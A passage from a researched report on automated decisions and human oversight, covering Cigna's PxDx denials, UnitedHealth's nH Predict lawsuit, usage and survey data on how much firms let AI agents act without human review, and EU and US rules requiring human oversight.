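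Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many of these claims without review because that cost less than reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that it would then reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per rejected claim. They also warned in their presentation of "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

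The insurer saves more when fewer people appeal. In one document, Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose, hypothetically, that each claim is for $200, and that each appeal costs the insurer $300 to handle and always succeeds. A hundred denials then save $20,000, and the five appeals cost $2,500 in handling and repaid claims. The insurer comes out $17,500 ahead even if all hundred denials were wrong. Patients suing Cigna allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that even fewer people appeal, roughly 0.2%.

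Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cigna disputes this picture in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in the system, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It adds that nobody is refused care because the review happens after treatment, that a clinic can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that clinics in its network shouldn't bill patients for rejected claims. Cigna also says that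 the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims in the system, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months, and quick payment of the other 4.7 million was a real benefit. But a high approval rate doesn't show whether the denials were right. An insurer that administers plans for employers also has a commercial reason to hold down the employers' costs, even if it doesn't keep the savings.

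Cigna says medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match, but Muney said PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He still defended the system, arguing that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that Cigna later relied on his explanation in court.

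Cigna also says that PxDx is not AI and doesn't involve an algorithm. A fixed list of matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna is right that it involves no machine learning. That makes PxDx useful evidence about economic pressure, because better AI can't explain why Cigna's doctors stopped opening files. Cigna adopted the system more than a decade before the 2023 reports. Ford's computer also only compared records, but Ford kept a clerk at the dock who could see the goods.

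In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the lawsuit proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, which the plaintiffs could amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they told the court that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that its witnesses would testify once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

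### nH Predict and the staff who were supposed to follow it

The UnitedHealth dispute concerns much more expensive care under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. After a hospital stay, some patients need weeks in a *skilled nursing facility*, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare typically covers stays of up to 100 days.

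Many insurers hired naviHealth to manage these stays. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 and, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and abilities with records of six million earlier patients, then estimates how long the patient will stay.

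Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The software predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care.

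An average will be wrong for many patients, so a person is supposed to examine each one. At naviHealth, case managers, usually nurses or therapists, followed the patients and could recommend more time, but a company doctor made the final decision to stop payment. Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers discouraged recommendations for more time. According to internal documents, the target was to keep total stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within less than 1% in 2023.

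One case manager had 27 patients, and the software predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If that was typical, the predicted stays for all 27 came to 459 days, and a 1% margin allowed fewer than five extra days in total. A single patient with pneumonia could use up those days unless others went home early.

Even with an excellent forecast, a case manager would often miss the target by chance. Suppose she has 300 patients a year, the predictions are right on average, and individual stays typically differ from them by eight days. Total stays would then exceed the predicted total by more than 1% in about 36% of years. She could meet the target reliably only by pushing some patients out sooner than they would otherwise have left.

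Former employees also described reviews that were hard to do properly. The case manager with 27 patients had recently handled 40, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. When staff complained that a doctor kept overruling their recommendations to continue care, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing its goals, including its length-of-stay goal.

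UnitedHealth told STAT that it did not use the tool to deny care or reward staff for doing so. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, that it applied to overall results rather than individual patients, and that missing it only led supervisors to look at the reasons. UnitedHealth has a reasonable case for managing these stays, because nursing homes long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary and many patients recover better at home. Several of the former employees considered the software useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

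### What the lawsuit against UnitedHealth has established

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026), they allege that the insurer used the nH Predict model in place of doctors to deny care and knew the model had a "90% error rate". The complaint bases that figure on denials that were overturned on appeal, so it doesn't measure how often the software was wrong.

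UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest account of the process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but not deny it. When they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. The company says coordinators stopped using the tool in May 2023 for any part of prior authorization.

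This design is sensible on paper because it makes approval easy and lets only doctors deny coverage. But UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care. The prediction can therefore influence when stopping payment is considered, even if no doctor ever sees it. A patient whose review is set for day 17 could lose coverage that day, which would not happen if the review were set for day 25. The company says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment.

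The court dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. In the remaining contract dispute, the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth broke the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could settle much of the argument. They include nH Predict's development goals, any evidence that UnitedHealth designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and records of how the company evaluated and paid the coordinators. It doesn't have to disclose the source code. The judge deferred the question of whether nH Predict actually decided coverage.

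In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the allegations and argued that the case should not cover patients beyond those named in it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. The lawsuit may never show whether the patients should have received more care, because the surviving claims concern who made the coverage decisions.

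### Project Nemo keeps a person for the payout

Allianz Australia uses far more recent AI for a much less serious decision. Its Project Nemo, launched in July 2025, uses seven agents to prepare claims of up to A$500 for food that spoiled during a power cut. They check, among other things, whether the policy covers the loss, whether the weather fits the customer's account and whether there are signs of fraud. An employee then reads their summary and decides on the payout. Allianz reports that the agents finish in under five minutes and that the time to settle a claim has fallen by 80%. It planned to extend the approach to other simple claims.

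Most errors in this AI chain would probably cost little. If the agents wrongly recommend payment and the employee agrees, Allianz loses at most A$500. If a check takes five minutes and costs A$4 in wages, and a wrong payment loses A$300 on average, the check is worth keeping only if it stops at least one wrong payment in every 75 claims. If the agents recommend wrong payments less often than that, Allianz will have a reason to let them pay claims without an employee's approval.

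Customers would have little to fear from that change if a person still handled the refusals. Small property claims would then work the way UnitedHealth describes for nursing care, where approval is easy and denial takes longer. The danger is that the employee sees only the agents' summary. If it wrongly shows that there was no storm, she may refuse a valid claim in good faith, and few customers will contest a refusal over a freezer full of food.

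### What the new rules require

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician has to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by saying its system only matches codes. It also covers reviews after treatment.

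But similar rules already existed while PxDx was running. California required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim, and Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. A former Cigna official said executives had worried about a legal grey zone and the company's lawyers approved the system. SB 1120 makes the duty more explicit, but a regulator still has to find out whether the doctor who signed a denial opened the file.

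SB 1120 probably does little for patients like Frances Walter either, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Since 2024, a federal rule has required insurers to base coverage decisions for those plans on each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but can't end payment on the prediction alone and must first have a clinician reassess the patient.

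Medicare is testing a similar arrangement in its traditional programme through the WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must review any denial. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work.

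That payment gives a contractor a reason to prefer reviewers who quickly agree with the software. Suppose, using invented figures, that the contractor receives 20% of a $5,000 saving, or $1,000, for each denial, and that a careful review costs $75 in wages. If careful clinicians would overturn one in ten of the software's recommended denials, reviewing ten would cost the contractor $750 in wages and $1,000 in lost income. The quality adjustment could offset this incentive, but only if Medicare can detect wrongful denials that nobody appeals.

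None of these rules guarantees the conditions a reviewer needs. Former employees said Cigna's doctors had neither the time nor the patient's file. The staff at naviHealth had the file but could damage their careers by disagreeing with the software too often. Research on complacency predicts some rubber-stamping even without such pressure. Insurers told investigators for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) that people made all final denials. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, the subcommittee wrote that it had nonetheless found ways in which employees may have been under pressure to follow the software.

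### What appeals reveal about wrong denials

The best recent figures on appeals come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. The reversal rate was 97% for denials issued by naviHealth and, according to the senators' letter, 99.7% for UnitedHealthcare.

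Of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed only 180, and the insurers reversed 171 of those, or 95%. Nobody re-examined the other 820. Judging from appeals alone, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 17%, if those 820 were all correct, to 99%, if they were all wrong.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than 95%. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some of them had strong cases. A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, since a hospital may send missing records only with the appeal. Still, if an insurer reverses 95% of appealed denials, its first review is clearly not working well, and HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed.

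Reversal rates also vary by type of care. Insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association, which cites a companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

These figures don't measure nH Predict, because they concern admission, for which UnitedHealth says it had stopped using the tool a year earlier. Most of the complaints about nH Predict concern patients who were already in a facility. According to the senators' letter, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities also more than doubled in the two years after its parent bought naviHealth. The software may have contributed to that increase, but the purchase also brought new staff, training and targets, which may have caused it instead.

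A better estimate requires re-examining denials whether or not the patient appealed. The inspector general did this for a sample of prior authorization denials from June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That study covered many kinds of care, so it isn't directly comparable with the nursing figures, but it shows how misleading the reversal rate can be. Even a much lower error rate can harm many people, because patients wrongly denied care may never appeal.

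### Data that would show a real review

An insurer or regulator would need several measures together, because each one can mislead.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time the reviewer spends on each denial | A few seconds, however long the file is | A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it |
| *Override rate*, the share of recommended denials that the reviewer rejects | Close to zero for every reviewer | The recommendations may be right |
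| Performance ratings of reviewers who disagree with the software | Lower ratings, whatever happened to the patients | Some may disagree for bad reasons |
| Appeals: how many, how many succeed, and how many winners lose coverage again | Most succeed, or new denials soon follow | Most patients never appeal |
| Independent second review of randomly chosen denials | Many were wrong | The second reviewer may rely on the same incomplete file |

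The table should include repeated denials because an insurer may deny payment again after a patient wins an appeal. Gloria Bent told STAT that she successfully appealed twice when naviHealth tried to end payment for her husband's care after brain surgery. A third denial came a few days after the second win, and this time she lost. An analyst who counted only appeals would record two wins and one loss, and would miss that all three denials concerned the same patient's care.

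A second review of randomly selected denials is the most informative measure and need not be expensive. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 200 hours, twice the time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 denials.

The senators have asked UnitedHealthcare for some of these data, including how many patients it denied again after a successful appeal and how many of its reviewers are doctors. With the number of doctors and the number of cases they decided, anyone could calculate the maximum average time they spent per case. For example, if 100 doctors each worked 1,800 hours a year and together decided 600,000 cases, they could have spent an average of at most 18 minutes per case, even if they did no other work.

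## How far delegation has gone: usage records and surveys

The cases so far are a poor guide to how common full delegation is, because most became known for being unusual. Reporters wrote about Klarna and Cigna because the stories were striking, and OpenAI and StrongDM described their own experiments because few other firms worked that way. Probably no one would write about an accounts department that tried an agent, found it unreliable and went back to its old routine.

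Usage records and surveys cover far more firms, but the main ones don't count how many workflows run from the initial request to the final action without a person checking. AI companies can measure how heavily customers use their agents, but they usually can't see whether anyone reads the results. Researchers can ask about this directly in surveys, though the answers depend on who responds and how they interpret the question.

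### Who uses Codex and how heavily

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared how OpenAI's workers, people on its business plans, and people with personal accounts used its agent Codex and its chatbot ChatGPT. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. The researchers measured output in *tokens*, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

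| Up to 11 June 2026 | OpenAI workers | Other organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of either product who used Codex in the past 28 days | Almost all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used reusable instructions that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

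The token shares make delegation look more widespread than it is, because a few heavy users produce most of the tokens. In other organisations, Codex generated nearly two-thirds of the output, although only about one user in six had used it. Among engineers in those organisations, Codex accounted for 88.3% of all tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens.

Token counts don't measure value either. An agent that fails four times and succeeds on the fifth attempt produces more tokens than one that succeeds at once. The median employee in OpenAI's legal department generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but surely didn't do 13 times as much legal work. Token counts also don't show whether anyone reviewed the output, since Codex generates the same number of tokens drafting a contract whether a lawyer then reads every clause or sends it unread.

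Codex users also began asking for larger pieces of work. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI model estimated these times from the requests, so the figures don't show whether Codex finished the work.

The figures also count users rather than tasks. If one request in 1,000 is that large, someone who sends 20 requests a month has a 2% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 300 has a 26% chance. Heavier use alone could produce the whole increase, but a fifteenfold rise in requests per user seems unlikely. The tasks probably did grow, but less than the figures suggest.

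People's first requests were also more than twice as likely as their fourth to involve work that would take a person more than an hour. They seem to hand over a large task and then send narrower follow-ups, which means at least some of them read what comes back.

The reusable instructions in the table are called *skills*. A skill can describe how a team prepares its monthly report, so nobody has to explain it to the agent again. The share of all Codex users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June. This looks like people turning single requests into workflows, though the count also includes skills that come with Codex, such as image generation.

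OpenAI studied its own product, and two of the academics on the paper were paid contractors for the company. Its workforce is also far from typical, since employees can use as much AI as they like and many already know the models well. The comparison between the groups is still useful because they had access to much the same technology. Johnston and colleagues argue that capability alone can't explain such large differences, and that adoption also depends on factors such as access to files, management's expectations and ways of reviewing the work.

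Usage within OpenAI's own departments supports this. Legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January. Codex's share of their tokens reached about 20% by early April, then rose to about 75% within a month. The company was running training sessions and promoting Codex for all kinds of work at the time, so the jump was probably due more to management than to gradually growing trust.

### More output than people can read

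On a typical day, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for about two and a half hours. An employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. To fit that work into an eight-hour day, she would have to run about nine agents at once and could give each less than seven minutes of attention per hour.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

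Some of an agent's output, such as notes it makes on the way to a result, may not need reading. Stopping to read holds up the work. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for human input account for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

These two companies are probably the worst places to estimate how common delegation is today, but they may show what will happen to checking at other firms once agents are cheap and everyone uses them. Junior positions have also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, which is how the Missing Junior Loop would begin.

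### What a single action can't reveal

In its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic also examined 998,481 *tool calls* by agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as looking up an order or sending an email. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Almost half the calls came from software engineering.

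Claude judged from the surrounding text whether a person was involved, and Anthropic checked these judgments against some of its own data. Claude was nearly always right when it concluded that nobody was involved. But it sometimes reported that a person was involved when nobody was, for example when an agent was only screening a message that a person had written. The true share with a person visibly involved at the time of the call is therefore probably below 73%. This doesn't count later review by a customer's employee, which Anthropic can't see.

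Many workflows can end in an irreversible action even if few calls are irreversible. For example, if every workflow took 50 calls and 40% of workflows ended with one irreversible payment, only 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, which is the share Anthropic found.

Counting calls also gives long workflows more weight. If a sample contains one coding session of 300 calls with a programmer present and 50 refunds of six calls each with nobody watching, a person is involved in half of the calls but in only one of the 51 workflows. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work with many calls in sequence, such as repeated edits to a file.

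Human involvement was less common in harder tasks. It showed in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. It also suggests that complex tasks may come from experienced users who allow the agent more freedom, as experienced Claude Code users do when they turn on automatic approval.

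This pattern fits the economics of AI chains, but people may still be checking complex work. If a programmer examines only the finished compiler, nearly all the calls that went into it will involve no person. The share of calls that involve a person falls as the chain gets longer, even if someone always checks the final result. A researcher would have to follow whole workflows to distinguish work that is checked only at the end from end-to-end delegation.

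Some of the agents' actions may not have been real. Anthropic found agents trading cryptocurrency with little human direction, but couldn't determine whether the trades involved real money. It also suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

### Why "automation" can include work that people read

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into *automation* and *augmentation*. A conversation counts as automation if the user asks for a finished result and gives little further input, as in "translate this document", or has Claude write a draft and then adjust it. In augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude, learns something, or asks for feedback.

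These definitions differ from those of Demirer and colleagues, who count a step as automated only if nobody verifies the output. The index counts it as automation when someone has Claude rewrite an email until it sounds right, even though that person has read every version.

The figures for Claude's website show no steady shift in either direction. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that augmentation made up 52% of use in November 2025, down from 57% a year earlier. It had fallen to about half of use in between. Anthropic (2026) found that it rose slightly again by February 2026.

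Businesses that connect Claude to their own software use it quite differently from people on the website. Anthropic (2025) classed 77% of that business use as automation, though the share had dropped sharply by February 2026. The drop may have come from Claude Code rather than from businesses bringing people back, since Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the same traffic and splits a programming job into many small requests. Claude's users as a whole may also have delegated more even though the website's figures stayed stable, because programmers were moving their work from the website to these more automated tools.

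Anthropic's newest report (June 2026) compared people who used its chat products with people who used Claude Code for the same kinds of output. A typical chat that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

Claude also had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest came from the different mix of outputs in the two products. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Sonnet models, so better models can't fully explain the difference. The product someone uses seems to affect how much she delegates, which supports the explanation that vendors shape delegation through their designs and defaults. But people who want to delegate may also choose Claude Code for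 that reason. Someone who sends only one prompt may also still do part of the task herself, as when a writer spends an hour editing the post afterwards.

One result from the same report is weak evidence against the economic explanation. If firms drop checks first where a reviewer's time is expensive, people should be less involved in highly paid kinds of work. Yet work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, so there is little sign that people leave highly paid work to Claude. The evidence is weak because the data cover only chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and because well-paid tasks may take more discussion.

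Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their use of Claude. Those who automated more were just as likely as others to report that they learned more with AI. This is slight evidence against Catalini and colleagues' prediction that people who hand over routine work will lose experience. But people are poor judges of skills they no longer practise, and Anthropic doesn't rule out such a loss in its report.

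### What developers of working agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents how much supervision the agents need. Between April and November 2025, they collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents already in use or in a pilot, and studied 20 other deployments through interviews.

Of the 86 agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate them. Developers often accepted less capable agents in return for more control over them. In the interviews, developers described releasing agents to their colleagues first, because errors would do less harm and someone could supervise. Even agents that served customers usually supported an expert, who checked the final output.

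This is the best evidence against the idea that most firms had already let agents run whole processes. But ten steps can be a whole workflow. The refund shop's agent needs only six to receive a request, pay the customer and confirm it, so a limit of ten wouldn't guarantee that anyone checked the refund before it went out. Human evaluation could also mean that experts judge a sample of answers while the team improves the agent, not that they check every result.

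The numbers are also imprecise. Every question was optional, and even if all 86 developers had answered the one about steps, sampling error alone would put the true share anywhere from 58% to 78%. Many respondents came through events at the University of California, Berkeley, or the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are more than a year old, and METR's time horizons have grown roughly tenfold in a year.

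The reasons developers gave for building agents fit the economic explanation. Among them, 80% wanted to increase productivity and 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spent on tasks, while only 12% mentioned reducing risk. Developers in the interviews also considered the cost of running an agent negligible compared with the cost of paying experts to do the work, which leaves human checking as the larger cost. Most therefore chose expensive models.

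### What managers say their firms do

Figures from surveys of managers vary widely. Anthropic surveyed 500 technical leaders and found that 57% used agents for multi-stage work, while 16% used them for processes that crossed departments. According to Fortune (2025), only 6% of companies in a survey of 603 business and technology leaders fully trusted agents to run their core processes alone. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services ran that survey in July 2025 with sponsorship from Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and cloud services.

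These results are compatible because the questions differ. A firm whose agent handles a refund in six steps uses agents for multi-stage work, whether a clerk approves each step or nobody checks any of them. The same firm might not trust an agent with its core processes. Questions about the future add further uncertainty. For example, 72% of leaders told Deloitte that agents were likely to significantly disrupt jobs in their organisations within two to three years.

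The technology publication VentureBeat asked more directly about dropping human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said their firms allowed some changes to live systems after only automated tests, or were preparing to within a year. The figure had been 75% a month earlier.

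Most of the 56% sounds less dramatic when the answers are separated.

| Answer in August 2026 | All 140 respondents | Respondents whose firms deploy autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow certain low-risk changes without human review | 27% | 32% |
| Are preparing to allow them within a year | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 35% | 42% |
| Don't deploy autonomous agents | 16% | Not applicable |

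Fewer than a third of the firms with agents had dropped the human check, and only for changes they considered low-risk. The other firms planned to drop it but had not yet done so.

About 118 of August's respondents worked at firms with autonomous agents. If July's group was about the same size and both were random samples, a 19-point fall would be too large to blame on chance. But the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each month had a different group. More of August's respondents had the final say on buying AI. That doesn't explain the drop, because the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. The two groups could still have differed in other ways, such as how many worked at banks.

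Results from earlier in the summer give another reason for caution. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) found that about one in 20 of 157 firms fully trusted automated tests of their agents. In VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, which covers July, that share had nearly tripled in a month. Firms rarely change their minds so quickly, so much of the increase is probably due to different firms answering. The earlier survey also found that two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. If that share is of all 157 firms, the comparable figure for August is 47%, not 56%. Three volunteer samples from one summer are too few to establish a trend.

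The surveys also offer a rough test of whether checks return after errors. In August, 61% of respondents whose firms tested agents before release said that at least one AI feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer in the past year. That might explain why more firms wanted to keep human review. But in July, the firms that had experienced such failures were the most likely to remove people, which is the opposite of what the economic explanation predicts. Firms with many agents probably have both more failures and more automation, so this comparison can't show whether failures lead firms to restore checks. Surveying the same firms before and after a failure would be more informative.

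Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often required the company to reorganise roles around AI. Like most evidence on adoption, these interviews come from a vendor's own customers, who are more likely to have found the product worth keeping.

### Why many firms still keep a person

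Some firms keep human checks because their agents still aren't reliable enough. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was the top challenge for the developers they studied. Three-quarters of the teams didn't use formal benchmarks, because few existed and new ones were hard to create. They relied on experts' feedback or compared versions of the agent in use. A firm that depends on experts' feedback to judge its agent would lose that measure of quality if it dismissed the experts.

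A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Some teams found that a newer model could break an agent they had built around the old model's behaviour, so they kept both running. Each upgrade then gives the firm another reason to have someone check the results.

Many firms also expect to spend more on checking. When VentureBeat asked in August which kind of spending on reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review, according to Plumb. Another 26% chose tools for monitoring agents in use, so human review's lead may be due to chance.

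Delegation also depends on how hard the work is to verify. Anthropic points out that people can test code by running it, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust in those fields. But that effort also makes checking expensive, so a firm that has already delegated such work would save more by skipping the checks.

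## Proposals for keeping human oversight effective

Many firms still keep a person in the process because their agents aren't reliable enough, and that reason will weaken as agents improve. A proposal meant to last therefore has to change the firm's incentives. It can require human checks, reserve them for the cases that matter most, make them cheaper, or make the firm pay for the errors it lets through.

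Suppose a check costs a firm $2 per case and prevents a $500 loss in 1% of cases, or $5 per case on average. If the firm bears 20% of the loss and other people bear the rest, the check saves the firm only $1 per case, so the firm drops it even though it prevents $5 of harm. This is the same externality problem as before, with rarer and larger errors.

| What changes | Cost of the check per case | Harm it prevents per case | The firm's share of that harm | What the firm does |
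|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 | Drops the check |
| A law requires a signature | $0.10 | None | None | Signs without reading |
| The firm checks only the riskiest tenth of cases | $0.20 | $4.00 | $0.80 | Keeps the check |
| Better tools make the check cheaper | $0.80 | $5.00 | $1.00 | Keeps the check |
| The firm pays for all the harm | $2.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | Keeps the check |

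The second row assumes that a regulator can see the signature but can't tell whether the signer read anything. The third assumes that the riskiest tenth of cases cause 80% of the losses and that the firm can identify those cases in advance.

### Laws that require a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. A separate article requires businesses that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority.

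Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, although two people must confirm a match from some biometric identification systems. An agent that issues refunds for kettles isn't a high-risk system, so the refund shop could remove its clerk without breaking Article 14.

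The duties don't apply yet. *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing on the law's timetable, says the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed them in 2026 partly because the technical standards were late. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Nobody will be able to measure whether Article 14 improves oversight for some time.

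Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the amendment only allowed more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The opposite worry is that the demands are too easy to meet, because Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and no minimum time per case. A firm could therefore appoint an overseer who has the authority to intervene but almost never does.

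Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human reconsider the decision.

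The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. That word seems to let a firm escape the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the lender couldn't explain the score.

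By the same reasoning, a doctor's signature on a medical denial shouldn't take the decision outside Article 22 if the doctor nearly always follows the software. But the evidence needed to prove this is usually in the company's own records. Regulators have the same difficulty with California's SB 1120, which reserves medical denials for clinicians.

Article 22 may not cover the refund shop, because a $60 refund may not be significant enough to count. If it did, customers could have a person review the decision only after a refusal and only if they asked. A customer who received too little and didn't notice wouldn't know to ask.

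### Whether required oversight makes things worse

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws and guidelines. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

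Green's first objection is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant, which increased detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

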